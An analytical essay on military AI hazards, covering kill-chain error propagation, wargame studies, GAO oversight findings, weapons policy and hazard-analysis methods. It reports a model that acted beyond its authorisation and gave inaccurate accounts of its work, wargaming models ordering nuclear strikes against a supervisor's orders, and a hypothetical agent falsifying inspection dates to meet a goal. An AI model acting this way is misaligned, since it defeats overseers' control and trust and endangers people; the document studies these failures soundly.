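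Khlaaf and Myers West apply the same reasoning to the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to assessing the strike. If a model mistranslates an intercepted phone call, a second system may attach the wrong meaning to a name, and a third may raise that person's priority. The officer at the end sees the name and priority but no sign that the translation was doubtful. One of their examples is an Israeli algorithm that used mobile-phone data to estimate how many civilians were in an area. It did not account for phones that were switched off or for children without phones. That algorithm had a single task, so the example shows that narrow systems can also pass errors down a chain.

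Engineers who connect narrow systems usually set the number and order of steps in advance, and they can test each handover between systems. An agent chooses many of its steps as it works. It may take 12 steps one day and 80 the next for the same request, and its supervisors may not know beforehand which other systems it will use.

### Misspecified goals and unauthorised action

A system can complete every step in a chain correctly and still cause harm if the goal people gave it differs from the one they intended. Suppose an officer tells an agent to reduce the number of overdue vehicle inspections to zero. The agent could book the inspections or change their due dates. Both satisfy the instruction, but changing the dates would leave trucks with worn brakes recorded as fit for use.

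A radar classifier that learns the background instead of the vehicle has a mild form of this problem, but it can only produce wrong labels. An agent with access to the maintenance records can alter them, and one with access to other networks may act entirely outside its assigned task.

OpenAI supplied evidence of this in late September 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. She said the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is complete, but had fallen short on staying within its scope and authorisation and on how it told users what work it had done. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model pressed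 on with tasks without asking for permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. It also showed more deception than its predecessor, which included inaccurate accounts of what it had and had not done. (The word "deception" here describes the model's outputs and does not establish that it had an intention to mislead.)

This evidence deserves some weight because OpenAI had a commercial interest in releasing the model. It also suggests a conflict between two things customers want, an agent that works around obstacles and one that respects the obstacles that are there for a reason. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said that the balance remains difficult, and OpenAI planned to investigate what had caused the regression. Training that rewarded persistence is a plausible but unestablished cause. The problem was serious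 enough to stop the launch, but the press accounts give no failure rates. OpenAI found the problem before release, which counts against any claim that testing general-purpose models is futile.

For an armed force, an agent's inaccurate account of an unauthorised action could be worse than the action itself. If US Army Cyber Command staff rely partly on agents' own reports to decide what agents may do alone, an agent that exceeds its authority and then misreports its work could be given more freedom as a result.

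### Guards and their limits

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, ask what could justify trust in systems that include AI. For the most critical conventional systems, engineers aim for less than one failure in a billion demands. No practical amount of testing can show that a system meets this target, so they also rely on a nearly complete understanding of how it works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such an understanding infeasible for trained models, whether narrow or general, because developers shape their behaviour by experiment and their inner workings are opaque.

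They propose trusting the model as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler systems that engineers do understand. For example, a model might plan a drone's route while ordinary software rejects any point outside a fixed area. If that software and the navigation work, no error in the model's plan can send the drone outside the area. Engineers can make this claim while knowing very little about the model.

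Such a guard needs a precise rule for what counts as an error. A simple program can check whether coordinates fall within a boundary, but not whether a summary omits something important. General-purpose models are therefore harder to guard in this way than most narrow ones. For them, Bloomfield and Rushby rely more on resilience, limiting the harm from a failure and recovering from it. They accept this approach where some failures are tolerable, but warn that it does not directly suit systems that are too important to fail. On this reasoning, a wrong supply order may be acceptable if a clerk can cancel it, but a wrong order to fire is not.

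They also observe that language ties AI more deeply into its social surroundings than designers may expect. Analysts who examine only the model and its immediate user may therefore miss hazards that arise elsewhere, for instance when another office copies a draft estimate into an order.

### Language models in simulated crises

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises two studies that used wargames to observe general-purpose models making a series of decisions. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4, act as national leaders who could negotiate trade, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five escalated at the start, sometimes suddenly, although peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones and nuclear use was rare. In 2025, Xu and colleagues tested twelve newer models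 and found that some took catastrophic actions without instruction, including nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and that better reasoning did not eliminate this behaviour.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer games with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them only as verbal descriptions.

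At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of actions.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose an extreme action short of all-out war, which the game then escalated through a feature that Payne had added to imitate accidents. When a player chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that this feature would replace it with one that was one to three steps more severe. Safety engineers are familiar with this problem of margins, in which a system that operates just below a dangerous limit is unsafe because ordinary malfunctions can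 carry it over.

Behaviour differed most between the nine games with no explicit deadline and the twelve with one. The escalation scores in the table run up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, with nuclear posturing at 175 and the first use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450.

| GPT-5.2 in Payne's games | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Median of its highest escalation score per game | 175 | 900 |
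| Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use | 17% | 100% |
| Wins against the other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

A team that tested GPT-5.2 only in the games without a deadline would have called it cautious. Payne concedes that he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details.

The rules also encouraged escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a big enough lead won the game. The models could see the results of earlier turns, so they could have learned that more severe actions gained more territory. Commanders therefore can't use the 95 per cent figure to estimate how often these models would recommend nuclear weapons in a real crisis. But the basic scoring was the same with and without deadlines, so the scoring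 can't by itself explain why GPT-5.2's behaviour changed so much between the two conditions.

Payne had no human players for comparison, but he cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

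### Objections and replies

Simulated crises differ greatly from staff work, which involves drafting orders, comparing options and summarising reports. Payne himself writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. His sample is also small, and he expected newer versions to soon replace the models he tested. His percentages therefore cannot be converted into error rates for a headquarters.

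The effect of deadlines may still carry over to staff work, which is full of them. If a model's advice changes sharply when a prompt mentions that time is short, unhurried exercises are the wrong conditions for testing a planning assistant. Payne recommends testing models under different time pressures for this reason. Whether the effect is large in ordinary planning tasks is unknown, but a headquarters could find out fairly easily by giving a model the same task with and without a deadline.

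Supporters of general-purpose models can also point out that these models make fewer errors than they used to, which matters a great deal for long tasks. If the error rate per step falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the chance of getting 50 steps right rises from about 60 to about 95 per cent. But people tend to give better agents longer jobs, and at 500 steps the chance is back to about 60 per cent. Readers may also check less. Someone who finds an error in one summary in a thousand, rather than one in ten, will probably stop looking, and the error they miss may be serious.

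Not all kinds of failure decline together. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at finishing tasks but worse at staying within limits. An average error rate can improve while the failure that matters most to an armed force becomes more common. Raza and colleagues found that existing safety benchmarks cover bias and toxic language extensively but system-level failures of agents only sparsely. Published scores may therefore show progress mainly on failures that are less dangerous to military users.

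The best objection to this view is that breadth can prevent accidents as well as cause them. A classifier that must choose from a fixed list of labels may label a bus as a tank if the list has no entry for buses, and no list can cover everything that might matter in a scene. A general-purpose model that can process images might report that the vehicle looks like a bus and that there are children beside it.

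This is a real advantage, but a model that can describe an anomaly may not do so reliably. Suppose one scene in a thousand contains something that should stop an attack, and a model flags 90 per cent of those scenes and 5 per cent of ordinary ones. In a thousand scenes it would raise about 50 false alarms and about one correct alarm, and a tired crew would soon learn to ignore it. The model may also describe a harmless object that is not there, or mention a real one so late in a long description that nobody reads that far.

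A designer could keep much of the benefit by letting the general-purpose model delay an attack but not approve one. Its false alarms would then cause delays, which can also be dangerous if the target is an incoming missile. The crew would still need to know how often the model fails to flag a bus. To measure that, engineers would have to choose a set of anomalies to test.

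## The view that use and organisation matter more than the kind of AI

A classifier that mistakes helicopters for drones is harmless in a photo archive but can be deadly when it cues a gun. Because of cases like this, some specialists would first ask what job a system does, who relies on it and how long those people have to notice a mistake, rather than whether the AI is narrow or general.

### Hazards stated system by system

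In *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), Wood, Robbins and colleagues survey military AI from missile guidance to email. They argue that criticisms of one system often do not apply to another, so anyone discussing a hazard should name the system that has it.

Two intelligence tools illustrate the point. Clearview AI has offered Ukraine a face-recognition system, and says it holds two billion images from Russian social media. Soldiers might use the system to identify the dead or screen people at checkpoints. The main dangers are false matches and a higher error rate for some ethnic groups. Another company, Primer, sells software that finds Russian speech in intercepted audio, then translates and summarises it. A speaker's appearance hardly affects this software's errors. Its likely weakness is local speech, because a system trained on speech from one region may wrongly classify an innocent expression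 from another as suspicious.

Wood and colleagues class both tools as narrow, and both process intelligence, but a test designed for one would miss the other's main fault. Testing the face matcher on every ethnic group in a country would not show how well the audio tool handles dialects.

A statement such as "military AI may be biased" is also too vague for a hazard log. A more useful entry would be "the face matcher at the checkpoint may match a civilian to a wanted soldier, and the guards may shoot before anyone checks". It gives a place, an error and a possible outcome, so an engineer can assign a severity and start to estimate a probability.

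The same error can be more or less hazardous depending on the job the AI does. Wood and colleagues note that a tool that sorts intelligence and one that nominates targets may make identical mistakes, and that the second is worse only because of what people do with its output. They also distinguish advisory systems from weapons that find their own target in the last stage of flight. Much of the danger from advisory systems comes from how people respond to a recommendation, for example through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Wood and colleagues think the concerns about the weapons are mostly about reliability.

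Their example of such a weapon is the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose algorithm was reportedly trained on more than 800,000 image frames. They note that this equals about nine hours of footage at cinema speed, and ask whether it is enough. The conversion is less informative than it sounds, because 800,000 well-chosen stills could cover far more situations than nine hours of film. A buyer would need to know how many different places, seasons and vehicles the frames show.

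The paper is a survey with no experiments, and it acknowledges that several of its descriptions rest on company marketing. It leaves out the details of deployment to save space, although it says that context usually matters far more than the system in deciding whether a use is permissible. It makes a good case for describing systems one at a time, but it does not measure how much of the danger comes from the use and how much from the system.

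### Normal accidents

The organisational part of this view is older than modern AI. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents because small failures, each harmless on its own, combine in ways that nobody foresaw. He called these accidents normal because they follow from the structure of the system, even if they are rare.

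Perrow expected normal accidents in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled if each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack for anyone to intervene. A nuclear power station has both properties, whereas a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and a university is complex but loosely coupled.

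Testing each component alone can miss accidents caused by interactions between components. Ten components form 45 pairs that might interact and 120 groups of three, while twenty form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and single-component tests cover none of these combinations. Safeguards also add possible interactions. If a team adds a language model to check the twenty components, it creates 20 new pairs, some of which may create hazards.

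An accident in April 1994 shows how this can happen in an armed force. Two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The helicopters were transmitting the wrong identification code for that zone and were on a different radio frequency from the fighters. The crew of a radar aircraft responsible for the airspace did not warn the fighter pilots, who flew past the helicopters and mistook them for Iraqi helicopters. Scott Snook, an army officer who later studied the accident, attributed it largely to "practical drift", in which each unit had adapted the written procedures to its own work over several years, and the adaptations did not fit together when the units had to work together.

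No AI was involved, so a rule about narrow or general AI would have changed nothing. But a classifier that reliably identified the helicopters as Black Hawks for the pilots could have prevented the deaths without any reform of the organisation. Interactions explain how the error got so far, but the quality of the last check still matters.

Perrow's theory has critics. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied aircraft carriers in the 1980s and found that crews ran complex, tightly coupled flight decks with few serious accidents. They attributed this to constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of deferring to whoever knew most about the problem. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected that Perrow had given no clear way to measure complexity or coupling, which makes it too easy to call a system complex after it has failed.

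For military AI, both properties depend heavily on the job. Staff who order spare parts may have weeks to question a forecast, while a crew defending a ship against a missile may have seconds. The kind of AI also matters. An agent that chooses its own steps can add complexity by linking systems that no designer meant to connect. If it also passes its results straight to another agent, it removes a pause in which a person might have noticed an error. Engineers can look for such interactions by mapping what each person or component controls and what feedback it receives, though trained components make this harder.

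### GAO's survey of ten projects

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence* on 14 October 2026. The report examines Responsible AI, the Pentagon's term for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The approach rests on six tenets from a May 2021 memorandum. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the memorandum signals what staff should do but is not a department instruction, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

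GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, such as military services and defence agencies, about one AI project each. Ten answers can establish little about the department's projects as a whole. For each result, the right-hand column of the table gives what the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all the department's projects would be if the ten had been a random sample.

| What officials answered | Officials, out of 10 | Compatible share of all projects |
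|---|---|---|
| Their team had identified risks in operational use | 6 | 26–88% |
| Requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets | 4 | 12–74% |
| They did not know whether the fielded system would be continuously monitored | 3 | 7–65% |

The survey covered less than 3 per cent of the 378 uses of AI that the department reported as of February 2026. GAO also selected the cases, so the ranges in the table understate the uncertainty. The survey shows that these problems exist in the department, but not how common they are.

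The six respondents who identified risks did what system safety requires, so their projects are not necessarily the worrying ones. The four who reported none may have run safer projects or may not have looked for risks. Some projects were at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know how the finished system will be monitored. Most respondents had taken at least the first steps towards following the tenets.

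Press accounts differ on the second answer. According to KJZZ, four officials said that their projects' requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, which could mean that some requirements conflicted with them. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) says that no requirements in those four cases matched the tenets. That could mean the contracts or specifications simply didn't mention responsible AI. The omission would still matter, since a supplier has little reason to build in monitoring that the customer didn't ask for.

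The cases GAO examined included automatic target recognition, usually a narrow task, and AI agents, which usually run on general-purpose models. The counts in the table combine the two kinds, so they can't show whether officials supervise one kind better or whether one kind had more accidents.

GAO's findings about the organisation are firmer because they don't depend on a sample. The division responsible for Responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council set up to share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four of the ten components told GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during that gap. One such problem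 was that offices interpreted the guidance differently, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

That resembles the early stage of Snook's practical drift, in which each office works out its own version of a rule and nobody compares them. However, none of these findings connects a vacant post or a missed meeting to an accident. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing needs, but had done neither by 22 October. Officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring.

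### What three policies require before fielding

Pentagon weapons policy follows part of this view. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, classifies weapons by what the human operator does rather than by how sophisticated the technology is, so a weapon's class does not depend on whether its software is narrow or general. The directive's January 2023 edition was still in force in spring 2026.

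The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard is flexible and does not require a person to control the weapon by hand. Developers must test the system in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. If the system can't finish an engagement within the intended time and area, it must stop or prompt the operator for more input. Commanders and operators need training in the system's limits, and developers must test it again if machine learning changes how it operates.

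Weapons the directive covers also need senior approval twice, before formal development and before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the head of research and engineering at the first and the head of acquisition at the second. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need, and the department must then notify Congress.

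The directive leaves out many of the systems that worry critics of general-purpose AI. It doesn't apply to cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. It therefore doesn't cover the agents that US Army Cyber Command runs on its networks, or a planning assistant on an office platform, even if an officer uses the assistant to compare plans of attack.

Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, is wider in scope and covers AI across defence, including support and office systems, throughout a system's life. The Ministry of Defence issued its first part, the binding directive, in November 2024. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer accountable for the responsible use of AI, and project teams must assess the ethical risks of what they are building. Higher risks need more senior approval. These rules would cover a planning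 assistant, although an assessment that understated its risks could still leave the decision to an official who is too junior.

According to GAO, the Pentagon's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a January 2026 memorandum, sets new timelines for AI development, calls for an "AI first" force and directs the department to measure how new AI affects its missions. It also calls for models free from suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. These demands concern speed and purchasing, and none is a test that a system must pass before troops use it.

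| | Directive 3000.09 | JSP 936 | January 2026 strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, with exceptions | AI across UK defence | AI across the US department |
| What decides how strict the checks are | The operator's role | The assessed risk | Sets no scale of checks |
| Main demand before fielding | Realistic testing and senior review | Risk assessment and approval at a matching level | Faster development and adoption |
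| Does it cover an unarmed planning assistant? | No | Yes | Yes, mainly to speed its adoption |

The passage on usage policies matters more if one believes that hazards come from use. A supplier's policy is a crude limit, written by people who may know little about military work, and an armed force has good reasons not to let a company decide which uses are allowed. But once that limit is removed, only the department can rule out an unsafe use, and for any system outside Directive 3000.09, a local office may make that decision.

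### Delay and its costs

The Pentagon's leaders have a serious argument for speed. In a January speech at SpaceX, reported by KJZZ, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that staffing and committee cycles lasting months or years were unacceptable, and that moving too slowly endangered national security more than "imperfect alignment" did (alignment is how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it). An army that fields a good mine detector a year late may lose soldiers it would have saved, and those deaths will not appear in any report on AI incidents.

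Delay fits the safety engineer's definition of a hazard only in some cases. If an enemy kills soldiers who lacked a new tool, the attack is not a mishap, because it is deliberate. Commanders would call the danger a risk to the mission. But if tired drivers keep crashing because a driver-alert system is held up in testing, the crashes are mishaps, and the delay has prolonged an existing hazard.

The army can compare the two risks by expected deaths. Suppose that crashes kill four soldiers a year and that the alert system would halve that number. Six more months of testing would then lead to one more death on average. Suppose also that an untested system has a 20 per cent chance of containing a fault that would kill ten people. Skipping the tests would then lead to two deaths on average, so the army should test. If the chance were only 5 per cent, the average would be half a death, and the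 army should field the system at once. The answer depends on a probability that the army can estimate only by doing some of the analysis it wants to skip. Hegseth's claim may be true of many systems, but it can't be true of all of them regardless of what they do.

Critics reply that safety work and speed need not conflict. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should be seen as the same thing as operationally effective AI. Testing shows troops whether a system works and when not to rely on it. The Democratic senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote in September that they were increasingly worried that the Pentagon was putting adoption and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance. Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, had complained in May 2025 that the department often left it unclear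 who was responsible for what.

The department, too, has claimed that safety work speeds up adoption. In its 2022 plan, it predicted that trustworthy systems would overcome users' hesitancy. Events since then give that prediction little support, at least for office tools. GenAI.mil gained about two million users in under a year while most posts in the Responsible AI division were empty, so rapid adoption evidently doesn't depend on a well-staffed safety office. User counts don't show whether those users know when the models are wrong.

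Some safety work, such as writing a charter for a council or keeping a record of past mistakes, would hardly delay a weapon. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) had already urged federal agencies in April to collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones. The need for speed is a much stronger argument against a year of trials than against a list that helps the next team avoid repeating an error.

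### Failures that follow a model

The main objection to this view is that some failures occur wherever people use a particular model. A supply office and an intelligence cell use AI for different purposes, but they might see the same fault in the same month if both rely on one base model and its supplier has just changed it.

Wood and colleagues themselves supply evidence for the objection. They attribute invented statements, faulty analysis and unpredictable outputs to large language models in general. They also cite research in which as few as 250 poisoned items in the training data compromised a model. They conclude that virtually all large language models are probably at risk, whichever office uses them.

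They go further and call every output of a language model a hallucination, because the same process produces both true and false statements. This label is of little help to a safety engineer, who has to distinguish a model that is wrong once in ten answers from one that is wrong once in a thousand.

Their advice is compatible with the objection. They consider "AI" too broad a term and want people to name the kind of AI instead, such as "large language model" or "computer vision system". A reader can accept this and still believe that language models share hazards that radar classifiers lack.

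Two of Wood and colleagues' cases show how the model and its use together determine the risk. GAMECHANGER, a Pentagon tool based on a large language model, helps staff find policy documents relevant to their work. Wood and colleagues think it avoids many of the usual problems because it mostly retrieves text and rarely writes it. Ask Sage, a platform for American government staff, also uses language models, but it produces text and code and can carry out tasks. They consider it exposed to all the usual problems. The models behind both tools tend to invent statements. In system safety terms, this tendency is a causal factor, and whether it can lead to a mishap depends on how the model is used.

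A rough formula helps compare the effect of the kind of AI with the effects of use and organisation. The expected harm in a year is the number of uses, times the error rate, times the share of errors that nobody catches, times the harm done by each uncaught error. The error rate depends on both the model and the task. The share that goes uncaught depends mostly on the organisation, and the harm done by each uncaught error depends mostly on the use.

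Suppose one model books meeting rooms and schedules aircraft inspections, doing each job 10,000 times a year with a 1 per cent error rate. Staff catch nine errors in ten, which leaves ten uncaught errors in each job. If a wrong booking costs $1,000 and a missed inspection costs $1 million on average, the yearly losses are $10,000 and $10 million, a thousandfold difference due solely to how the model is used. If the inspection office then loses staff and catches only half of the errors, its losses rise fivefold to $50 million, although the model is unchanged.

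Now suppose that staffing stays the same but an update raises the model's error rate to 3 per cent. Losses triple in both jobs, and in every other office where the update has the same effect. The change is smaller than the thousandfold gap between the two jobs, but it happens in all these offices at once, and none of them can see its full extent from its own records. With these numbers, an armed force with time to examine only one thing should examine how the model is used. It would still miss the common cause unless it compared offices that rely on the same model.

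If a hazard log is organised only by use, teams that use the same model for different tasks may miss each other's warnings. Suppose a supply clerk discovers that a model sometimes turns "not before 1 June" into "by 1 June". The entry goes under supply, and a team planning air operations with the same model may not see it. A second index, by model and version, would let that team find the entry. Somebody has to maintain the index and send out the warning, and the Pentagon's council for sharing such knowledge went more than half a year without a meeting.

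## Can standard hazard analysis find what a trained component will do?

Safety engineers have several methods for finding hazards, most of which grew out of work on hardware and hand-written software. A trained component is harder to analyse because its behaviour comes from data rather than rules someone wrote.

An invented example shows how much each method can find. A patrol ship has a camera and a classifier that labels every small boat within two kilometres "hostile" or "neutral". If the label is "hostile", the software turns a gun towards the boat and sounds an alert. The commander decides whether to fire, and a gunner carries out the order.

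### Functional hazard analysis

In a functional hazard analysis, engineers list what each part of a system is supposed to do and work out what could happen if it did this wrongly, late or not at all. They don't need to know how the software works inside, so they can start before anyone has decided whether to train a model or write ordinary code.

The classifier's function is to label each boat and cue the gun. Engineers might list four ways for this to go wrong.

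| Failure | What could follow | Worst outcome | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong hostile | The gun turns towards a fishing boat and the commander orders fire | Civilians die | Catastrophic |
| Wrong neutral | The gun stays still while an attack boat approaches | Sailors die | Catastrophic |
| Late | The label arrives when an attack boat is too close to stop | Sailors die | Catastrophic |
| Unstable | The label keeps changing and the gun swings back and forth | The moving mount crushes a sailor | Catastrophic |

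Each failure could kill someone, so all four get the highest severity.

The first row is an example of the civilian harm that Change 1 to MIL-STD-882E covers. Hales reports that the plan behind the change called for features such as a pre-planned abort after launch. Some missiles may allow that, but nobody can stop a shell once it is fired, so anything that protects the fishermen has to happen before the gun fires.

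The second row involves a deliberate attack, so it is not strictly a mishap, but engineers should still keep it. The easiest way to mislabel fewer neutral boats as hostile is to raise the score required for the "hostile" label, which also mislabels more hostile boats as neutral. A team that recorded only the first kind of error could make the ship less safe and record the change as an improvement.

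Engineers can derive a requirement from the third row without knowing anything about neural networks. A boat at 40 knots covers 1,000 metres in about 49 seconds. If the commander needs 20 seconds to decide and the gun crew needs 15 seconds to stop the boat, the label has to arrive within 14 seconds.

But the analysis does not show when a failure will occur. "Wrong hostile" is a single row, whether the cause is low sun, a stack of fishing rods or a flag that was not in the classifier's training data.

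### Software control categories

Engineers can estimate the failure rate of a pump or a valve from records of similar parts. The Department of Defense rules this out for a single software function, because software is generally specific to one application and data on other software do not apply to it. Engineers instead classify software by how much control it has over dangerous hardware.

They combine this software control category with the severity of the mishap to get a software criticality index. The index sets the level of rigour, which is the amount of analysis and testing the software needs. The table gives the index for a catastrophic mishap, with versions of the small-boat system as examples.

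| Software control category | Version of the small-boat system | Index | Required work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | The label fires the gun and nobody can step in | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | The label fires the gun after a delay in which an independent mechanism can stop it | 1 | As above |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | The label only cues the gun, a person must complete the command, and independent backups cover every hazardous condition | 2 | As above, without code |
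| 4. Influential | The label helps staff to plan later patrols | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |
| 5. No safety impact | The label goes into an archive | 5 | None |

*Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) explains that a lower category number means more autonomy and therefore more effort to assure reliability. The effort required also depends on severity. If designers replaced the gun with a loudspeaker that hails the boat, the worst outcome might be Negligible. Even fully autonomous software would then have an index of 4 and need only safety-specific testing.

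Category 3 requires redundant, independent protection against each hazard, so having a person in the loop is not enough to put the software there. At night, a commander who has only the label can't check it independently. That version of the system probably belongs in category 2, which also covers displays that require an operator to take an immediate, predetermined action. To reach category 3, designers might add a thermal camera with separate software to catch boats wrongly labelled hostile, and a radar alarm for any fast-approaching boat to catch those wrongly labelled neutral.

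The standard does not prohibit skipping the required work. If the tasks for index 1 are incomplete, the engineers must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the tasks or prepare a formal acceptance of the High risk, and a user representative must agree before anyone accepts it. A classifier that nobody can fully analyse may therefore still go to sea if a named official signs the risk acceptance.

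### The Navy study

Code analysis is the hardest of these tasks to perform on a trained model, because the model's distinction between a fishing boat and an attack boat depends on perhaps millions of numbers rather than on a rule an engineer can read.

Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, examined what this means for the standard methods. The three engineers work for the US Navy, whose weapons-safety office funded the study. They invented a system in which two robots walk to a recipient and deliver hazardous packages, and they counted delivery to the wrong person as a catastrophic mishap. The robots follow satellite navigation until they are close, when a "seeker" based on image recognition takes over. Both have to arrive at once because the recipient will not wait for the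 second package. (The paper describes no weapon, but the design closely resembles two guided missiles converging on one target.)

The team found no gaps in how functional analysis identifies safety-significant functions, because the severity, control category and criticality index are the same whether or not a function uses machine learning. But they concluded that completing the full set of tasks for index 1 would probably be impossible for a trained function. Testing every possible input is no substitute, since it would take too long even for small systems.

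Their main remedy is to give trained software less control. When a mishap could be catastrophic, they consider category 3 the best a designer can achieve for software that commands dangerous hardware or supplies safety-critical information. But they add that category 3 is harder to reach because trained software is often the only part of a system that examines the data.

Nagy and colleagues also want engineers to question whether to use machine learning at all. They propose special treatment for any function that developers built from approximations, such as simulated data, or from a sample of the cases it will meet. Even a straight line fitted to sample points would qualify. For any such function, the developer has to explain why ordinary code would not do, and why neither a person nor conventional equipment can check the result. On the patrol ship, this might lead designers to drop the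 classifier at close range and rely on a fixed rule about speed and course.

The second half of the study covers subsystem hazard analysis, in which engineers look inside one part of the system and at its connections. The worked example is a small classifier in the robots' planning software that uses 17 attributes to choose among five classes. For corrupted inputs, the team suggests that engineers ask whether the corruption calls for extra training data, whether they can find or create enough of it, and whether the data would represent the real fault.

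Suppose the link from the ship's camera drops every third frame in heavy rain. A subsystem analysis would show whether the training images included such gaps, but a functional analysis would not, because it treats the classifier as a single box. The answer may still be of limited use if the developers can only simulate the missing frames and nobody knows how closely the simulation matches the real fault.

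The study is a weak test of how well the methods find faults. The team had finished the design analysis of its invented system but was still building it, so there was no operating record to compare the analysis with. The study does show that engineers can fill in the standard tables for trained functions, but it is still unknown whether they would do so correctly for a real weapon.

### STPA and the control loop

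Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is based on systems theory, while traditional techniques are based on reliability theory, which concerns how often parts fail, as Leveson (2013) explains in *STPA Primer*. In her account, accidents happen when a system does not keep its own behaviour within safe limits. A broken part can cause this, but *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies STPA to a medical robot, notes that unsafe interactions between parts that all work correctly can also cause it.

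Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent, then describe the system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller sends commands to a process and gets feedback from it. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) divides the controller into a process model, which is its set of beliefs about the process, and a control algorithm, which selects a command to suit those beliefs. A controller can be a person or software, though for software a "belief" is only a stored value.

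On the patrol ship, the process is the gun and the nearby boats. Camera images go to the classifier, which sends a cue to the gun and a label to the commander's display. The commander also has radar, a radio and lookouts. If he orders fire, the gunner shoots, and the commander learns how the boat reacts through the same camera, radar and lookouts. Above him, a headquarters sets the rules for opening fire and receives his reports.

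Analysts next look for the circumstances in which each command would be unsafe. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) lists four types of unsafe control action. The table applies them to two commands on the ship.

| Type of unsafe control action | The classifier cues the gun | The commander orders fire |
|---|---|---|
| Needed but not given | No cue while an attack boat approaches | No order while an attack boat approaches |
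| Given when unsafe | Cue towards a fishing boat | Order against a fishing boat |
| Too early or too late | Cue when an attack boat is too close to stop | Order before the radio warning is over |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The gun loses an attack boat that passes behind a buoy | Firing continues after the boat has surrendered |

Some entries repeat the functional analysis, but firing on a boat that has surrendered is new. No list of labelling errors would include it, because the label may have been right when the gun opened fire.

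The last step is to explain how each unsafe action could happen. For example, suppose the unsafe action is an order to fire on a fishing boat. The classifier, which receives only camera images, labels the boat "hostile". The commander calls the boat on the radio, and the skipper answers that he is fishing. The answer cannot change the label, because the classifier does not receive it. The commander sees that the label is still "hostile", concludes that the system has taken his answer into account and still rates the boat as a threat, and orders fire.

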